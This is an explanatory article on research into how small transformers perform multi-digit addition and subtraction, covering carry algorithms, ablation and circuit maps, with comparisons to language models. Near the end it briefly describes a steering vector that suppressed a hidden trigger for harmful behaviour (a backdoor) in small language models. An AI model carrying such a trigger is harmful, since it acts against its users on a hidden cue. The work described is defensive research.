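# Quirke, Neo and Barez's "Arithmetic in Transformers Explained"

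## What did the researchers want to explain, and which models did they train?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to work out which calculations inside a trained neural network turn its input into its output. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained several dozen small networks to add and subtract whole numbers of 5 to 15 digits, then looked inside them to find how they did it. An earlier version of the paper, from February 2025, was titled "Arithmetic in Transformers Explained".

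Quirke, Neo and Barez chose arithmetic because it let them test explanations of how a network works. For most tasks nobody knows the correct algorithm, so it is hard to tell whether a proposed mechanism is real or only looks plausible. With addition, anyone can compute the right answer to every question, at least one exact method is known, and it is clear which questions are hardest. A network may still use a different method from the one people learn at school. Quirke and colleagues cite 2023 work by Neel Nanda and others on a small network that added numbers modulo a fixed number by turning them into rotations around a circle.

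### Transformers, circuits and nodes

The models are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which here are single characters, so "12345+67890=" is twelve tokens. It predicts the next token from the sequence so far, appends that token to the end, and repeats until the answer is complete. It therefore produces the answer from left to right, highest digit first, whereas a person adding on paper starts with the units.

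At each token position, the model holds a long list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer adds to these numbers. Within a layer, attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one, each with its own weighting of the earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each position separately. Only attention heads move information between positions, so a model of this kind needs at least one to add two digits.

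Reverse-engineering a circuit means finding the components that together produce some behaviour and stating what each one computes and passes on. The paper's unit of analysis is the node, which is one attention head or one MLP layer at one token position. A five-digit question and its answer, which has a sign and six digits, take up 19 tokens. A model with two layers, each with three attention heads and an MLP layer, has eight components at every position and so 152 nodes.

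Three techniques recur in the work on these nodes:

- Ablation replaces a node's output, usually with its average over many questions. If some answer digits then go wrong, the model needed the node for those digits.
- Activation patching replaces the output with the one that the same node gave on another question. If the answer changes as predicted, the node carries the information that the researchers thought it did.
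- Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which a set of long lists of numbers varies most. Researchers can then plot a node's outputs on a flat page and see whether they fall into groups, such as "carry" and "no carry".

### The one-layer model of 2023

The project grew out of a smaller study, Quirke and Barez's *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), which analyzed how a model with one layer and three attention heads added five-digit numbers. ICLR, a machine learning conference, published the study in 2024.

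The researchers first listed what any correct method must compute for a pair of digits: the last digit of their sum, whether they produce a carry, and whether they sum to exactly 9, in which case a carry from the right makes them produce one too. Then they ablated the model one token position at a time. Nothing the model computed before the "=" sign affected the answer. It did the whole calculation at 6 of the 18 positions (this model's answers had no sign), computing about one answer digit at each.

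For a digit in the middle of the answer, the three heads attend to three neighbouring digit pairs. One head adds the pair directly above the answer digit and drops any carry. Another detects whether the next pair to the right produces a carry, sums to 9 or does neither. The third detects only whether the pair to the right of that produces a carry. That makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and Quirke and Barez proposed that the MLP layer stores the correct digit for each, though they had not shown this by experiment. They had better evidence for the heads' roles. On questions without carries, ablating the adding head raised the average loss (the measure of error used in training) from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

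Three digit pairs are enough to follow a carry through one pair that sums to 9, so the model could do 45+55. It failed on 445+555, where the carry from the units has to pass through two such pairs, because the units pair is outside the three pairs it uses to work out the thousands digit. In the 2026 revision of the later paper, Quirke and colleagues report that the one-layer model answered 555+446 with 0901 instead of 1001, and that its overall accuracy was 99%. (The 2023 pseudocode would give 0001, which also has a 0 in place of the leading 1.)

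### Why carry cascades are hard, and how rare they are

A carry cascade is a carry that passes through one or more pairs of digits that sum to 9. In 555+448=1003, the first digit of the answer is 1 only because the rightmost digits, 5 and 8, produce a carry that passes through both of the other pairs. If the 8 becomes a 4, the answer is 0999, and every digit changes. Someone adding from right to left already knows the carry when they reach the thousands digit, but a transformer has to work it out before it produces its first digit.

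Such questions are also scarce. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to 10 or more and 10 sum to exactly 9. A random five-digit question therefore has a carry that starts in the units and runs through all four higher pairs with probability

0.45 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. Each further digit makes the full-length cascade ten times rarer, and for ten-digit numbers the figure is about 1 in 2.2 billion. A model that always got these questions wrong would still score almost perfectly on a random test, and random training data would give it very little occasion to improve.

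Shorter cascades are more common. In a five-digit question, a carry that passes through at least two pairs can start in the units, tens or hundreds, so its probability is 3 × 0.45 × 0.1², or 1.35%. This is consistent with an accuracy of about 99% for a model that fails on these questions and few others.

### Training data and set-up

The new models' vocabulary consists of the ten digits and the signs +, -, =, * and /, with the last two included for later work on other operations. Each training step used 64 freshly generated questions, so a run of 40,000 steps covers about 2.6 million questions. Five-digit addition alone has 10 billion possible questions. With about 10 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a model is also too small to store all the answers. Quirke and colleagues conclude that an accurate model must be computing its answers rather than recalling them, which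 seems right.

The researchers found that their early models failed mostly on long cascades, in which a carry (in addition) or a borrow (in subtraction) passes through several digit pairs. Such cases are rare in random questions, so the researchers changed the question generator to produce them far more often than chance would. Typical examples are 44445+55555 and 54321+45679, in which every digit pair above the units sums to 9. In the 2026 revision, 60% of the training data is enriched with rare cases. The researchers also wrote a set of edge cases by hand for validation and kept them out of training.

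The loss was the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, averaged over the answer's tokens. Training stopped when the loss was very low, for example 2 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.99999998 for the correct token. Most runs took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

Enriched data did not solve the problem alone. The 2023 model had already trained on extra cascades. In the February 2025 version, Quirke and colleagues list what they tried before they found a model shape that worked:

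- Still more cascades in the training data made training faster but did not lower the loss.
- A fourth or fifth attention head in a one-layer model did not help.
- Writing out "equals" in place of "=", which gave the model several more steps between the end of the question and the first answer digit, did not help.
- Two layers with only two heads each did not help.

The smallest model that substantially lowered the loss had two layers with three heads each. The second layer probably helps because its heads can use what the first layer computed at earlier positions, such as partial results about carries. The heads in a one-layer model can use only the tokens themselves.

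The researchers settled on two layers for models that only add or only subtract, and three for most models that do both. A few of these mixed models have two or four layers. All the models have three or four heads per layer.

### The family of models and its accuracy on addition

The 2026 revision covers 46 models: 16 for addition, 7 for subtraction and 23 mixed. Quirke and colleagues tested each on a million questions and describe a model as 99.999% accurate if it got fewer than 10 wrong. Twenty-nine models met that standard on every operation they were meant to perform. Subtraction was harder to train, with only 2 subtraction models meeting the standard, compared with 13 addition models and 14 mixed ones.

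The table gives the addition models as the February 2025 version lists them. There too they number 16, of which 13 are accurate.

| Digits | Layers | Models | Training steps | Wrong answers per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 30,000 | 12,621 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 15,000 and 40,000 | 0 and 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 15,000 to 40,000 | 2 in one model, 0 in the others |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 45,000 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 45,000 | 0 |
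| 9 | 2 | 1 | 45,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 50,000 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 50,000 | 3 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 | 50,000 | 1 |
| 14 | 2 | 1 | 60,000 | 199 |
| 15 | 2 | 1 | 80,000 | 10 |

The one-layer model is a comparison, and its error rate of 1.26% shows how much the second layer helps. Every two-layer model for up to 13 digits is more than 99.999% accurate, but the two models for the longest problems are not. In the abstract of the 2026 revision, the researchers still report this accuracy for most models "on 5-15 digit problems". In the February 2025 version, they claimed it for addition only up to 13 digits, which the table supports.

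The 15-digit model misses the threshold by one answer. It made 10 errors in a million questions, so its true error rate could be between about 5 and 18 per million, and it might well pass a second test. The 14-digit model is much worse, but probably not because of length, since the 15-digit model did better. The 14-digit model trained for 20,000 fewer steps and ended with a loss about 60 times higher, so longer training might have closed the gap. There is only one addition model of each length from seven digits upwards, so the table doesn't show whether differences between them come from length or from chance variation between training runs.

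The paper has gone through several versions. It first appeared in February 2024 as "Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits". The February 2025 version, "Arithmetic in Transformers Explained", reported 44 models, but its tables have only 41 rows: 16 addition models, 2 subtraction models and 23 mixed ones. Another version followed in October 2025, and then the 2026 revision, which has the present title and 46 models. The five models it adds to the 41 in the earlier tables are all subtraction models.

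## How do the models add?

"Arithmetic in Transformers Explained" proposes that the models break addition into small calculations, which it calls sub-tasks. Some sub-tasks deal with a single pair of digits, such as the two tens digits, and others pass information about carries from one pair to the next.

### Three states instead of two

In the notation of the 2026 revision, SA is the last digit of a pair's sum, so 5 and 8 give 3. ST records whether the pair produces a carry, and has three possible values:

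- 1 if the pair sums to 10 or more, in which case it always produces a carry.
- 0 if it sums to 8 or less, in which case it never does.
- U, for "uncertain", if it sums to exactly 9, in which case it produces a carry only if it receives one from the right.

In the February 2025 version, the researchers called these values ST10, ST8 and ST9. SA and ST each depend on only two digits, so a network can learn them as lookup tables with an entry for each of the 100 possible pairs.

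A rule called TriAdd combines the states of neighbouring positions. If the higher position's state is U, the result is the lower position's state. Otherwise, the result is the higher position's state. A pair of digits that sums to 12 always produces a carry and a pair that sums to 4 never does, so only a U depends on the digits to its right.

Applying TriAdd repeatedly gives SV, the resolved carry out of a position once all the lower digits are taken into account. With the units as position 0:

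SV₀ = ST₀, with U counted as 0

SVₙ = TriAdd(STₙ, SVₙ₋₁)

The units need their own line because no carry can enter them, so a units pair that sums to 9 never produces one. The formula in the 2026 revision is ambiguous on this point. For 555+444, this exception makes every SV 0 and the answer 0999, whereas without it every position would be U and could not be resolved.

Each answer digit is then SA plus the resolved carry from the position to its right, modulo 10:

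Aₙ = (SAₙ + SVₙ₋₁) mod 10

The units digit is simply SA₀, and the extra digit at the front is the SV of the highest pair. For 555+448 the values are:

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 | 5 + 8 |
| SA | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| ST | U | U | 1 |
| SV | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The units pair sums to 13, so its SV is 1. The tens pair is U, so it takes the units pair's SV of 1, and the hundreds pair, also U, takes the same value from the tens pair. The leading digit is therefore 1. The hundreds and tens digits are both 0, because each pair sums to 9 and the carried 1 makes 10. The units digit is 3, so the answer is 1003.

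Two states would not be enough. If the model recorded only whether each pair of digits sums to 10 or more, it would record no, no, yes for both 555+448=1003 and 115+118=0233. The leading digit is 1 in the first answer and 0 in the second, so no rule that uses only these flags can get both right. With three states, the first question gives U, U, 1 and the second gives 0, 0, 1.

However, a model could hold the missing information in another form. Two digits can't add up to 19, so SA is 9 only when the pair sums to exactly 9. SA and a yes-or-no carry together therefore contain all the information in ST.

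TriAdd also gives the same result however the positions are grouped. Before it reads the last units digit, a model can therefore compute whether the hundreds and tens together will pass on a carry. Designers of electronic adders have long sorted positions in the same way, into those that generate a carry, pass one along or absorb it.

### How the researchers arrived at it

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) worked out the three-state carry, their third hypothesis, in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*. They used a five-digit model with two layers of three heads each. The model answered a million test questions without a mistake.

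They began with the sub-tasks of the one-layer model, in which Quirke and Barez had found SA, a yes-or-no carry and a yes-or-no test for a sum of 9. The attention patterns of the two models looked similar. Perhaps the larger one used the same flags and simply followed the 9s further. On this hypothesis, the thousands digit receives a carry in any of these cases:

- The hundreds pair sums to 10 or more.
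- The hundreds pair sums to 9 and the tens pair sums to 10 or more.
- The hundreds and tens pairs both sum to 9 and the units pair sums to 10 or more.

The logic is correct, but it needs more flags for each higher digit. The leading digit of a five-digit sum depends on five carry flags and four sum-to-9 flags, and this model had to compute that digit by the "=" sign. Ablation showed that only five attention heads and five MLP layers contributed to it. The researchers thought this was too few for so many separate calculations and dropped the hypothesis. Their argument is suggestive but not decisive, because it depends on how much a single node can compute.

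Their next idea needed far fewer values. The model would store the whole sum of each pair of digits as one number from 0 to 18, then add any carry from the total to its right. In 555+448, the running totals would be 13 for the units, 10 for the tens and 10 for the hundreds. The last digit of each total is an answer digit, and its first digit is the carry. The model would then have all the answer digits by the "=" sign.

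The experiments ruled out this scheme, though the researchers called it "feasible, elegant and compact" and thought it reflected human ideas of good code. The model still computed SA separately at each position where it produces an answer digit, which it would not need to do if it already had the digits.

They suggested two reasons. First, the model learns the separate SA calculations early in training because they are enough for simple questions, and once the loss is low there is little pressure to replace them with something neater. Second, the model doesn't need to finish early, because at the "=" sign it has to produce only the leading digit and can leave the next digit until the next token.

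For the third hypothesis, the researchers wrote pseudocode and adjusted it until it fitted their measurements. One attention head, for example, affected the four highest answer digits but not the last two, so the pseudocode had to use that head's result in exactly those four calculations. The 2024 version had a slightly different combining rule from the present one, which relabelled a pair as a 9 if it summed to 8 or less and received a carry. The relabelling never changed an answer, because only a final value of 10 counted as a carry.

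Quirke and colleagues then implemented the algorithm in Python and ran a million additions without an error. This is good evidence that the algorithm is correct but no evidence that the model uses it, since the rejected running-totals scheme would also have passed.

### The five-digit model, node by node

That model's answers had no sign, so a question and answer took 18 tokens and the model had 144 nodes. Quirke and colleagues found by ablation that it used 36 of them (21 attention heads and 15 MLP layers), all at positions P8 to P16. The numbering starts at P0, so the "=" sign is P11. The table lists the calculations that the researchers assigned to each position, translated into the 2026 notation. A5 is the leading answer digit and A0 is the units digit.

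| Position | Token there | Proposed calculation | Answer digits affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| P8 | Hundreds digit of the second number | ST of the hundreds | A5, A4 |
| P9 | Tens digit of the second number | ST of the tens | A5, A4, A3 |
| P10 | Units digit of the second number | SV of the tens | A5, A4, A3, A2 |
| P11 | = | ST of the two highest pairs, then the final SV | A5 |
| P12 | A5 | SA of the ten-thousands, SV of the thousands | A4 |
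| P13 | A4 | SA of the thousands, SV of the hundreds | A3 |
| P14 | A3 | SA of the hundreds, SV of the tens | A2 |
| P15 | A2 | SA of the tens, SV of the units | A1 |
| P16 | A1 | SA of the units | A0 |

From P12 onwards, two of the three first-layer heads jointly compute SA and the third handles the carry, except at P16, where there is no carry. The MLP layers then combine SA and the carry into a digit. The pseudocode accounts for all 15 MLP layers but only 19 of the 21 heads that the model uses.

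Principal component analysis gave the main evidence for three states. The researchers took questions in which a given digit pair summed to 8 or less, to exactly 9, or to 10 or more, and plotted the outputs of individual heads. In nine combinations of a head and an answer digit, the outputs formed clusters that matched these categories, and seven of the nine showed three clusters.

The other two, for heads at P10 and P15, showed only two clusters. Both heads read the units pair, where a sum of 9 has the same effect as any smaller sum, so an accurate model needs only two states there. The exceptions therefore fit the theory rather well. Still, clusters show only that the information is present in a head's output, and the researchers had no similar method for the MLP layers. Where the pseudocode assigns a calculation to both a head and an MLP layer, they could not tell which part each performed.

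At P14, the model produces the hundreds digit, which depends on whether the tens produce a carry. Activation patching showed that the model works out this carry again from the two tens digits, even though it could reuse the result from P10, which the pseudocode already treats as fully resolved. It relies on P10 only when the two results differ, which happens when the tens sum to 9 and the units produce a carry (4.5% of random questions). The researchers think the model learned the simple calculation first, because it usually gives the right digit, and later added the information from P10 for the remaining cases.

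The same thing seems to happen at the other answer positions. The hundreds pair can affect A3, yet ablating P8, where the model first computes the hundreds' ST, affected only A5 and A4. The tens can affect A2, but ablating P9 did not, and the units can affect A1, but ablating P10 did not. In each case, the answer digit depends on the early positions only for pairs more than one place to its right. For the pair immediately to its right, the model apparently uses the digits themselves again, as the one-layer model did.

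### A gap in the map

None of this shows how the model combines the carries. The pseudocode assigns several TriAdd steps to heads at P11, P12 and P13 that would need results from P8 to P10, but these are first-layer heads and have no access to those results. In the patching results, heads also responded to fewer digit pairs than the pseudocode implies. The head at P11 that was supposed to resolve the carry out of the thousands responded only to the thousands pair, and the head at P10 that was supposed to resolve the tens responded to the units pair.

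Results from P8 to P10 can reach later positions only through second-layer heads, but the 2024 map shows none in use. Ablating the early positions causes errors in later digits, so the map must be incomplete. Perhaps several second-layer heads carry the same information, so removing one at a time does no visible harm. In a later version of the paper, the map of another five-digit model shows second-layer heads in use.

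In 2024 the researchers called the model "known-good", meaning they understood its algorithm and circuits, had identified and tested every edge case, and knew of no way to make it fail. The accuracy tests support the last of these claims. The claim to understand the circuits was premature, because the researchers' map of them gave no workable location for the step that makes long cascades possible.

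### Testing the resolved carry

The researchers returned to this step in the 2026 revision, acknowledging that their earlier analyses had left the question of the resolved carry open. They tested for SV in four models: six- and eight-digit addition models, and six- and eight-digit mixed models, which also subtract. Besides ordinary activation patching, they used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another and leaves the first component's other effects unchanged.

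In the smaller sum 155+248=403, for example, the hundreds digit is 4 only because the carry from the units passes through the tens. In 155+244=399 there is no carry, so the hundreds digit is 3. If a model has an internal signal for the resolved carry when it produces the hundreds digit, then replacing that signal with the one from the second sum should turn the 4 into a 3 without changing the other digits.

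The four models behaved this way. Swapping only the carry that decided a digit changed exactly that digit, while matched control swaps did not. The controls matter because a crude disturbance can also make a model produce a wrong digit. Here the digit changed in the specific way the carry predicts, which is much stronger evidence for SV than the clusters were.

The researchers also found that no single node was necessary for the resolved carry, so several nodes must compute it together or be able to replace one another. The earlier method, which ablated one node at a time, can therefore miss a calculation that the model performs in several places. This may be why the second-layer heads were absent from the 2024 map.

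The final step, in which the model combines the carry with SA, behaved like a step function. The digit stayed the same until the carry signal passed a threshold, then switched to the next digit. A carry should work this way, because it either adds one to an answer digit or leaves it unchanged.

### The written algorithm and the one in the models

These tests confirm that the models compute a resolved carry, but their method and timing differ from the written algorithm's. The algorithm gives each digit pair a three-state value, and TriAdd resolves all of these values by the "=" sign. The researchers instead found a yes-or-no carry for each digit. The models resolved a cascade only when producing an answer digit that depended on it, two or three tokens later than in the algorithm.

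The delay probably arises because the newer models need their answer digits later. The five-digit model of 2024 had to produce its leading digit at the "=" token, whereas the newer models produce the answer's sign there, which in addition is always "+". They produce the leading digit one token later, then the remaining digits one token at a time. Nothing in training rewards a model for resolving a carry before it needs it. The researchers also gave this as one reason the running-totals hypothesis failed.

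The two-state carries are harder to reconcile with the algorithm. A yes-or-no carry and SA together contain the same information as ST, so a model can follow a cascade without a separate U. But storing yes-or-no carries and sorting out the 9s at each answer digit is a different procedure from chaining three-state values, even though both always give the same answers. In this respect it looks more like the first rejected hypothesis, which has separate flags, than like TriAdd.

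The claims in the 2026 abstract allow for this difference. The researchers write that they derived their algorithms from structure they found in the models, and that the accurate models share "one circuit skeleton". They also write that the causal tests confirm the resolved carry in representative models and rule out several candidate mechanisms. The skeleton consists of the required sub-tasks, each at a valid position and in a valid order. Models that share it can still represent a carry differently or resolve it at different times.

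The evidence supports the weaker claim that the models compute SA, detect carries and resolve them across several digits, and that the resolved carry determines the answer. It does not show that they execute TriAdd step by step. The difference matters to anyone intervening in such a model, because in the four models tested, the cascade is still unresolved at the "=" sign, where the written algorithm would have a finished carry to edit.

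## Do all the models share one algorithm, and would larger models use it?

Quirke and colleagues worked out the five-digit addition circuit largely by hand. They needed a faster method for dozens of models, so they wrote software that searches a trained model for the sub-tasks in their algorithms.

### How the search works

The software first records which earlier tokens each attention head attends to, and which answer digits go wrong when it ablates each node on its own. This step doesn't rely on any assumptions about arithmetic.

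The software then compares these facts with a description of each sub-task. The description lists the digits the sub-task needs, the token positions where the model could perform it, the sub-tasks that must come earlier, and what should go wrong without it. To find SA for the hundreds, for example, the software looks for a node that reads both hundreds digits at the token where the model produces the answer's hundreds digit. Ablating that node must make that digit wrong. For subtraction, the model must also compare the two numbers to tell whether the answer is negative. Ablating a node that makes this comparison should change the answer's sign.

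In the 2026 revision, the search found the full circuit skeleton in all 27 accurate addition and mixed models. This count excludes the two accurate models that only subtract.

The models differ in how they fill in the skeleton. The five-digit model of 2024 computed ST for the hundreds, then the tens, and so on as it read the digits. One six-digit addition model follows no obvious order:

- At the tens digit of the second number, it computes ST for the hundreds and the tens.
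- At the units digit, it computes ST for the thousands.
- At the "=" sign, it computes ST for the units, and for the tens a second time.
- At the answer's sign, just before it has to produce the leading digit, it computes ST for the two highest pairs.

The second calculation for the tens is redundant, and so are several nodes that detect a simple yes-or-no carry. The four six-digit addition models each use 17 MLP nodes, but between 28 and 35 attention nodes. Models also differ in when they resolve a carry and which heads deliver it to the answer digit.

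Only 17 of the 27 models reached the skeleton from a random start. The researchers started the other 10, which are among the 14 accurate mixed models, from the weights of a trained addition model, so those had much of the addition circuit from the beginning. The 17 include two pairs of addition models with the same length, shape and random seed. The models in each pair differ only in how long they trained, so each pair may be one training run stopped at two points. About 15 separate runs is still a good number for this kind of research, but all 13 accurate addition models have the same shape, with two layers of three heads.

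### What a search for predicted parts can prove

A search like this can be biased toward finding what the researchers expect. Some of the basic structure is also unavoidable. For example, the hundreds digit of a sum depends on the hundreds digits of both numbers, so any accurate model must have attention heads that read them, and removing those heads will usually make the answer wrong.

The search also doesn't show exactly what a node computes. A head that reads 5 and 8 might itself compute that their sum ends in 3, or it might pass both digits to an MLP layer that does so. The software would label the head as SA in both cases.

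Quirke and colleagues reply that most of their tests could have failed. This is a fair answer for the parts of the skeleton that arithmetic does not require. For example, the models calculate SA separately at each answer position, which is why the running-totals hypothesis failed.

### Is the map enough to run the model?

The 2026 revision adds a test that does not depend on the names the researchers give to nodes. They ablated all the nodes outside their map of a model at once and checked whether the model could still do arithmetic. If the map is complete, the model should stay accurate.

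In a five-digit addition model, the map contained 48 of the 152 nodes. Keeping only these preserved 94% of the model's baseline accuracy, or 62% under a harsher form of ablation. Random sets of 48 nodes preserved none of it.

The random sets were a weak comparison, because if a model had just ten indispensable nodes, a random choice of 48 out of 152 would include all ten less than once in 100,000 tries. The 94% is better evidence, since it shows that less than a third of the nodes can produce nearly all of the model's performance. The drop to 62% suggests that the other 104 nodes still contribute.

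The same test showed that the map of a six-digit mixed model was incomplete. With only the mapped nodes in place, the model's subtraction accuracy fell to between about 37% and 50%. The researchers found that the map was missing roughly ten attention heads, mostly duplicates of one another, that deliver borrows in the last layer. Subtraction accuracy recovered when they restored these heads. The map of an eight-digit mixed model had the same kind of gap.

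The original search missed these heads because it ablated nodes one at a time. When two heads deliver the same borrow, removing either one leaves the answer correct, so the software records both as unused. The published counts of useful nodes are therefore probably too low, especially for mixed models.

The missing heads mean that a map can contain every sub-task on the researchers' list and still leave out parts the model needs. They do not cast doubt on the sub-tasks that the search did find.

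### How the claim changed

The idea of a common algorithm goes back to the one-layer study of 2023. Quirke and Barez trained a second model with a different random seed and optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and had it begin each answer with a "+". Using ablation, they found the same three sub-tasks as in the first model, and the new model failed on the same long cascades. They concluded that a transformer trained on addition "converges to a consistent algorithm", though two models are limited evidence for such a general claim.

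In 2024, the researchers called their five-, six- and ten-digit addition models "known-good" and wrote that all used the same algorithm with minor variations. Seven mixed models shared the same sub-tasks. The researchers took this to imply a common algorithm, but did not call these models known-good because they did not fully understand them. In the February 2025 version, they claimed a shared algorithm for fifteen models.

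The 2026 revision covers more models but claims less about each. The 27 accurate models share a basic structure, but the researchers report detailed causal evidence for the resolved carry in only four models. They also rate the strength of their own tests, and the table shows the ratings for six of them.

| What the researchers did | Models | What they found | Their rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept only the mapped nodes | Five-digit addition, six- and eight-digit mixed | The map is enough for addition but not for subtraction | Medium-high |
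| Restored the missed heads | Six- and eight-digit mixed | Duplicate heads in the last layer deliver borrows | Medium |
| Replaced what one node passes to another | A few worked examples | Several connections deliver the deciding carry | Medium |
| Looked for the resolved carry inside the model | A few worked examples | It appears late, when the model produces the answer | Medium |
| Changed the carry signal gradually | Models of five sizes, and mixed | The answer digit switches at a threshold | Medium-high |
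| Looked for a simple switch between adding and subtracting | Six-digit mixed | There is none, and the selection involves many dimensions of the model's activity | Medium-high |

The gap in the last row is substantial. In mixed models, many nodes are polysemantic, serving both operations, so the model has to select the right result for the question. The researchers know roughly where this selection happens but have not reduced it to a signal that is easy to read or edit.

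Even when models share the same basic algorithm, an edit to the carry that works in one model may do nothing in another that determines the carry earlier or in a different way.

### Do language models add this way?

In the February 2025 version, the researchers limited their claim to models that read each digit as a separate token. In the 2026 revision, they did not claim that the results transfer to frontier models, the largest and most capable systems.

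Tokens determine where carries occur. Llama 3.1, a family of language models from Meta, has a single token for every number up to 999. It can learn 236+418 as a relation between two tokens, with no carry between positions. Longer numbers still need carries between tokens, but long cascades are much rarer, because two random three-digit groups sum to exactly 999 only one time in 1,000.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how three mid-sized language models add short numbers and found something quite different from chains of carries. The models represented each number as a point on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat at regular intervals. Changing the helix changed the models' results in addition and subtraction. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining the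 helices of the two numbers into the helix of the sum. They call this the "Clock" algorithm because it resembles turning the hands of a clock.

The most detailed example is *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, which describes an "addition module" in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The module represents each number by its position on several circles, each recording the remainder after division by a different number. For 17, the remainders are 1 on the circle for 2, 2 on the circle for 5, 7 on the circle for 10, and 17 on the circle for 100. To add 6 and 8, the module adds their remainders on every circle in parallel, which gives the positions for 14. Llama uses the same module to find the month six months after August. It converts August to 8, adds 6, and converts 14 to February.

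To test whether the module causes the answer, researchers at Goodfire moved its output around the circles, and the month changed. They had to make the signal many times stronger than it naturally is, and they call their account "compelling, but incomplete".

Addition on the circle for 10 gives the last digit of a sum, as SA does. But nothing in the module corresponds to ST or to a carry, because the tens digit comes from the other circles, such as the one for 100.

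Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of pathways estimates the rough size of the sum, while another calculates the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produce 95. Claude, too, calculates the last digit separately, but it uses a rough estimate in place of the carry.

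This shortcut works for short numbers because a model that knows the last digit can identify the sum from an estimate that is off by less than 5. For 15-digit numbers, the estimate would still have to be that close to a total in the hundreds of trillions, so a rough estimate would not be enough. The small models had to learn to add long numbers one digit at a time, from a training set full of cascades, so it is not surprising that they learned to follow carries.

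Size alone does not explain the difference, because the network that Nanda and others found adding by rotation was also small. The format of the numbers and the questions in the training data probably matter at least as much as size.

Long additions in a language model are a closer comparison. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Peixu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that a few attention heads in the middle layers control the carry, each handling carries of a different length. They attribute failures on long numbers to these heads not attending to the whole sequence. They raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 2% to 38% on 20-digit additions by intervening in the model while it answered. Further training produced an additional mechanism for complex cases, but the model still struggled with numbers of new lengths.

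So language models can have separate components for carries, as the small models do. But heads that specialize in carries of different lengths look more like the separate flags of the first rejected hypothesis than like TriAdd, which uses one rule for a cascade of any length. The failure also resembles that of the one-layer model, which could follow a carry through only one pair of digits.

In October 2025, Quirke and colleagues wrote that most language models fail at multi-digit addition and gave this as a reason for their work. Mistral-7B dates from 2023, so its 2% result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. A stronger reason to study small adders than any continuing weakness in large models is that explanations of small adders can be checked exactly.

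### What other research has reused

The researchers released the trained models, the results of their analysis and the search software. Much of the software is generic, including the part that records which tokens a head reads and which answer tokens depend on it. Studying another task would require new descriptions of sub-tasks.

According to the 2026 revision, a later project on database queries, *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025), reused the toolkit. Its dataset pairs requests in English with commands in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For example, it pairs "Show me the salary from employees" with "SELECT salary FROM employees". The dataset has five levels of difficulty and nine variants, each with 100,000 examples. Neo also co-wrote the paper, which was published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

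The project moved from models trained from scratch to existing language models of 33 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, which the researchers trained further on the new task. To find circuits, they used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much each connection between components matters without patching each one separately. They then ablated every attention head outside the circuit, a test similar to the one they used on the arithmetic models.

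In one of the smallest models, 14 heads were enough to recover 85.4% of the accuracy on basic queries. In the two larger models, the most important connections often involved MLP layers, and the few heads that the method selected recovered only 5–10%. Harrasse and colleagues then kept a whole layer whenever any head in it seemed important. In the 500-million-parameter model, which is still fairly small, they had to keep 14 layers to recover 71.6%, so they could locate the calculation much less precisely.

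### The argument for small "analog" models

Quirke also co-wrote *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), which argues more generally for learning about large models from small ones. The ML Anthology index lists it under the NeurIPS 2025 conference. The paper proposes that any laboratory releasing a frontier model should also have to release a small "analog" of it. This proposal depends on the claim that safety and interpretability methods developed on small models "reliably transfer" to much larger ones.

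Their main evidence concerns steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. In an experiment by Narmeen Oozeer, a co-author of the proposal, and others, a vector from a 500-million-parameter model suppressed a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. A small network then translated the vector for two larger models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where it cut the trigger's success rate from about 100% to under 5%. In another study, vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters worked in one with 8 billion.

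These results are encouraging, but the target models are far smaller than frontier systems. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may appear only in the largest models and that research on transfer is at an early stage. A steering vector can also move between models that calculate differently, as long as a simple mapping connects their representations of a concept such as refusal.

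An analog in this sense has the same training data and objectives as the frontier model and a similar architecture, learns from its outputs, and has 0.5% to 5% of its parameters. The arithmetic models are not analogs, because they were trained only on digits and signs and have no larger counterpart. Upadhyay and colleagues do not cite the arithmetic work as evidence for transfer, and even if their argument is correct, it gives no reason to expect that a language model carries digits the way the arithmetic models do.
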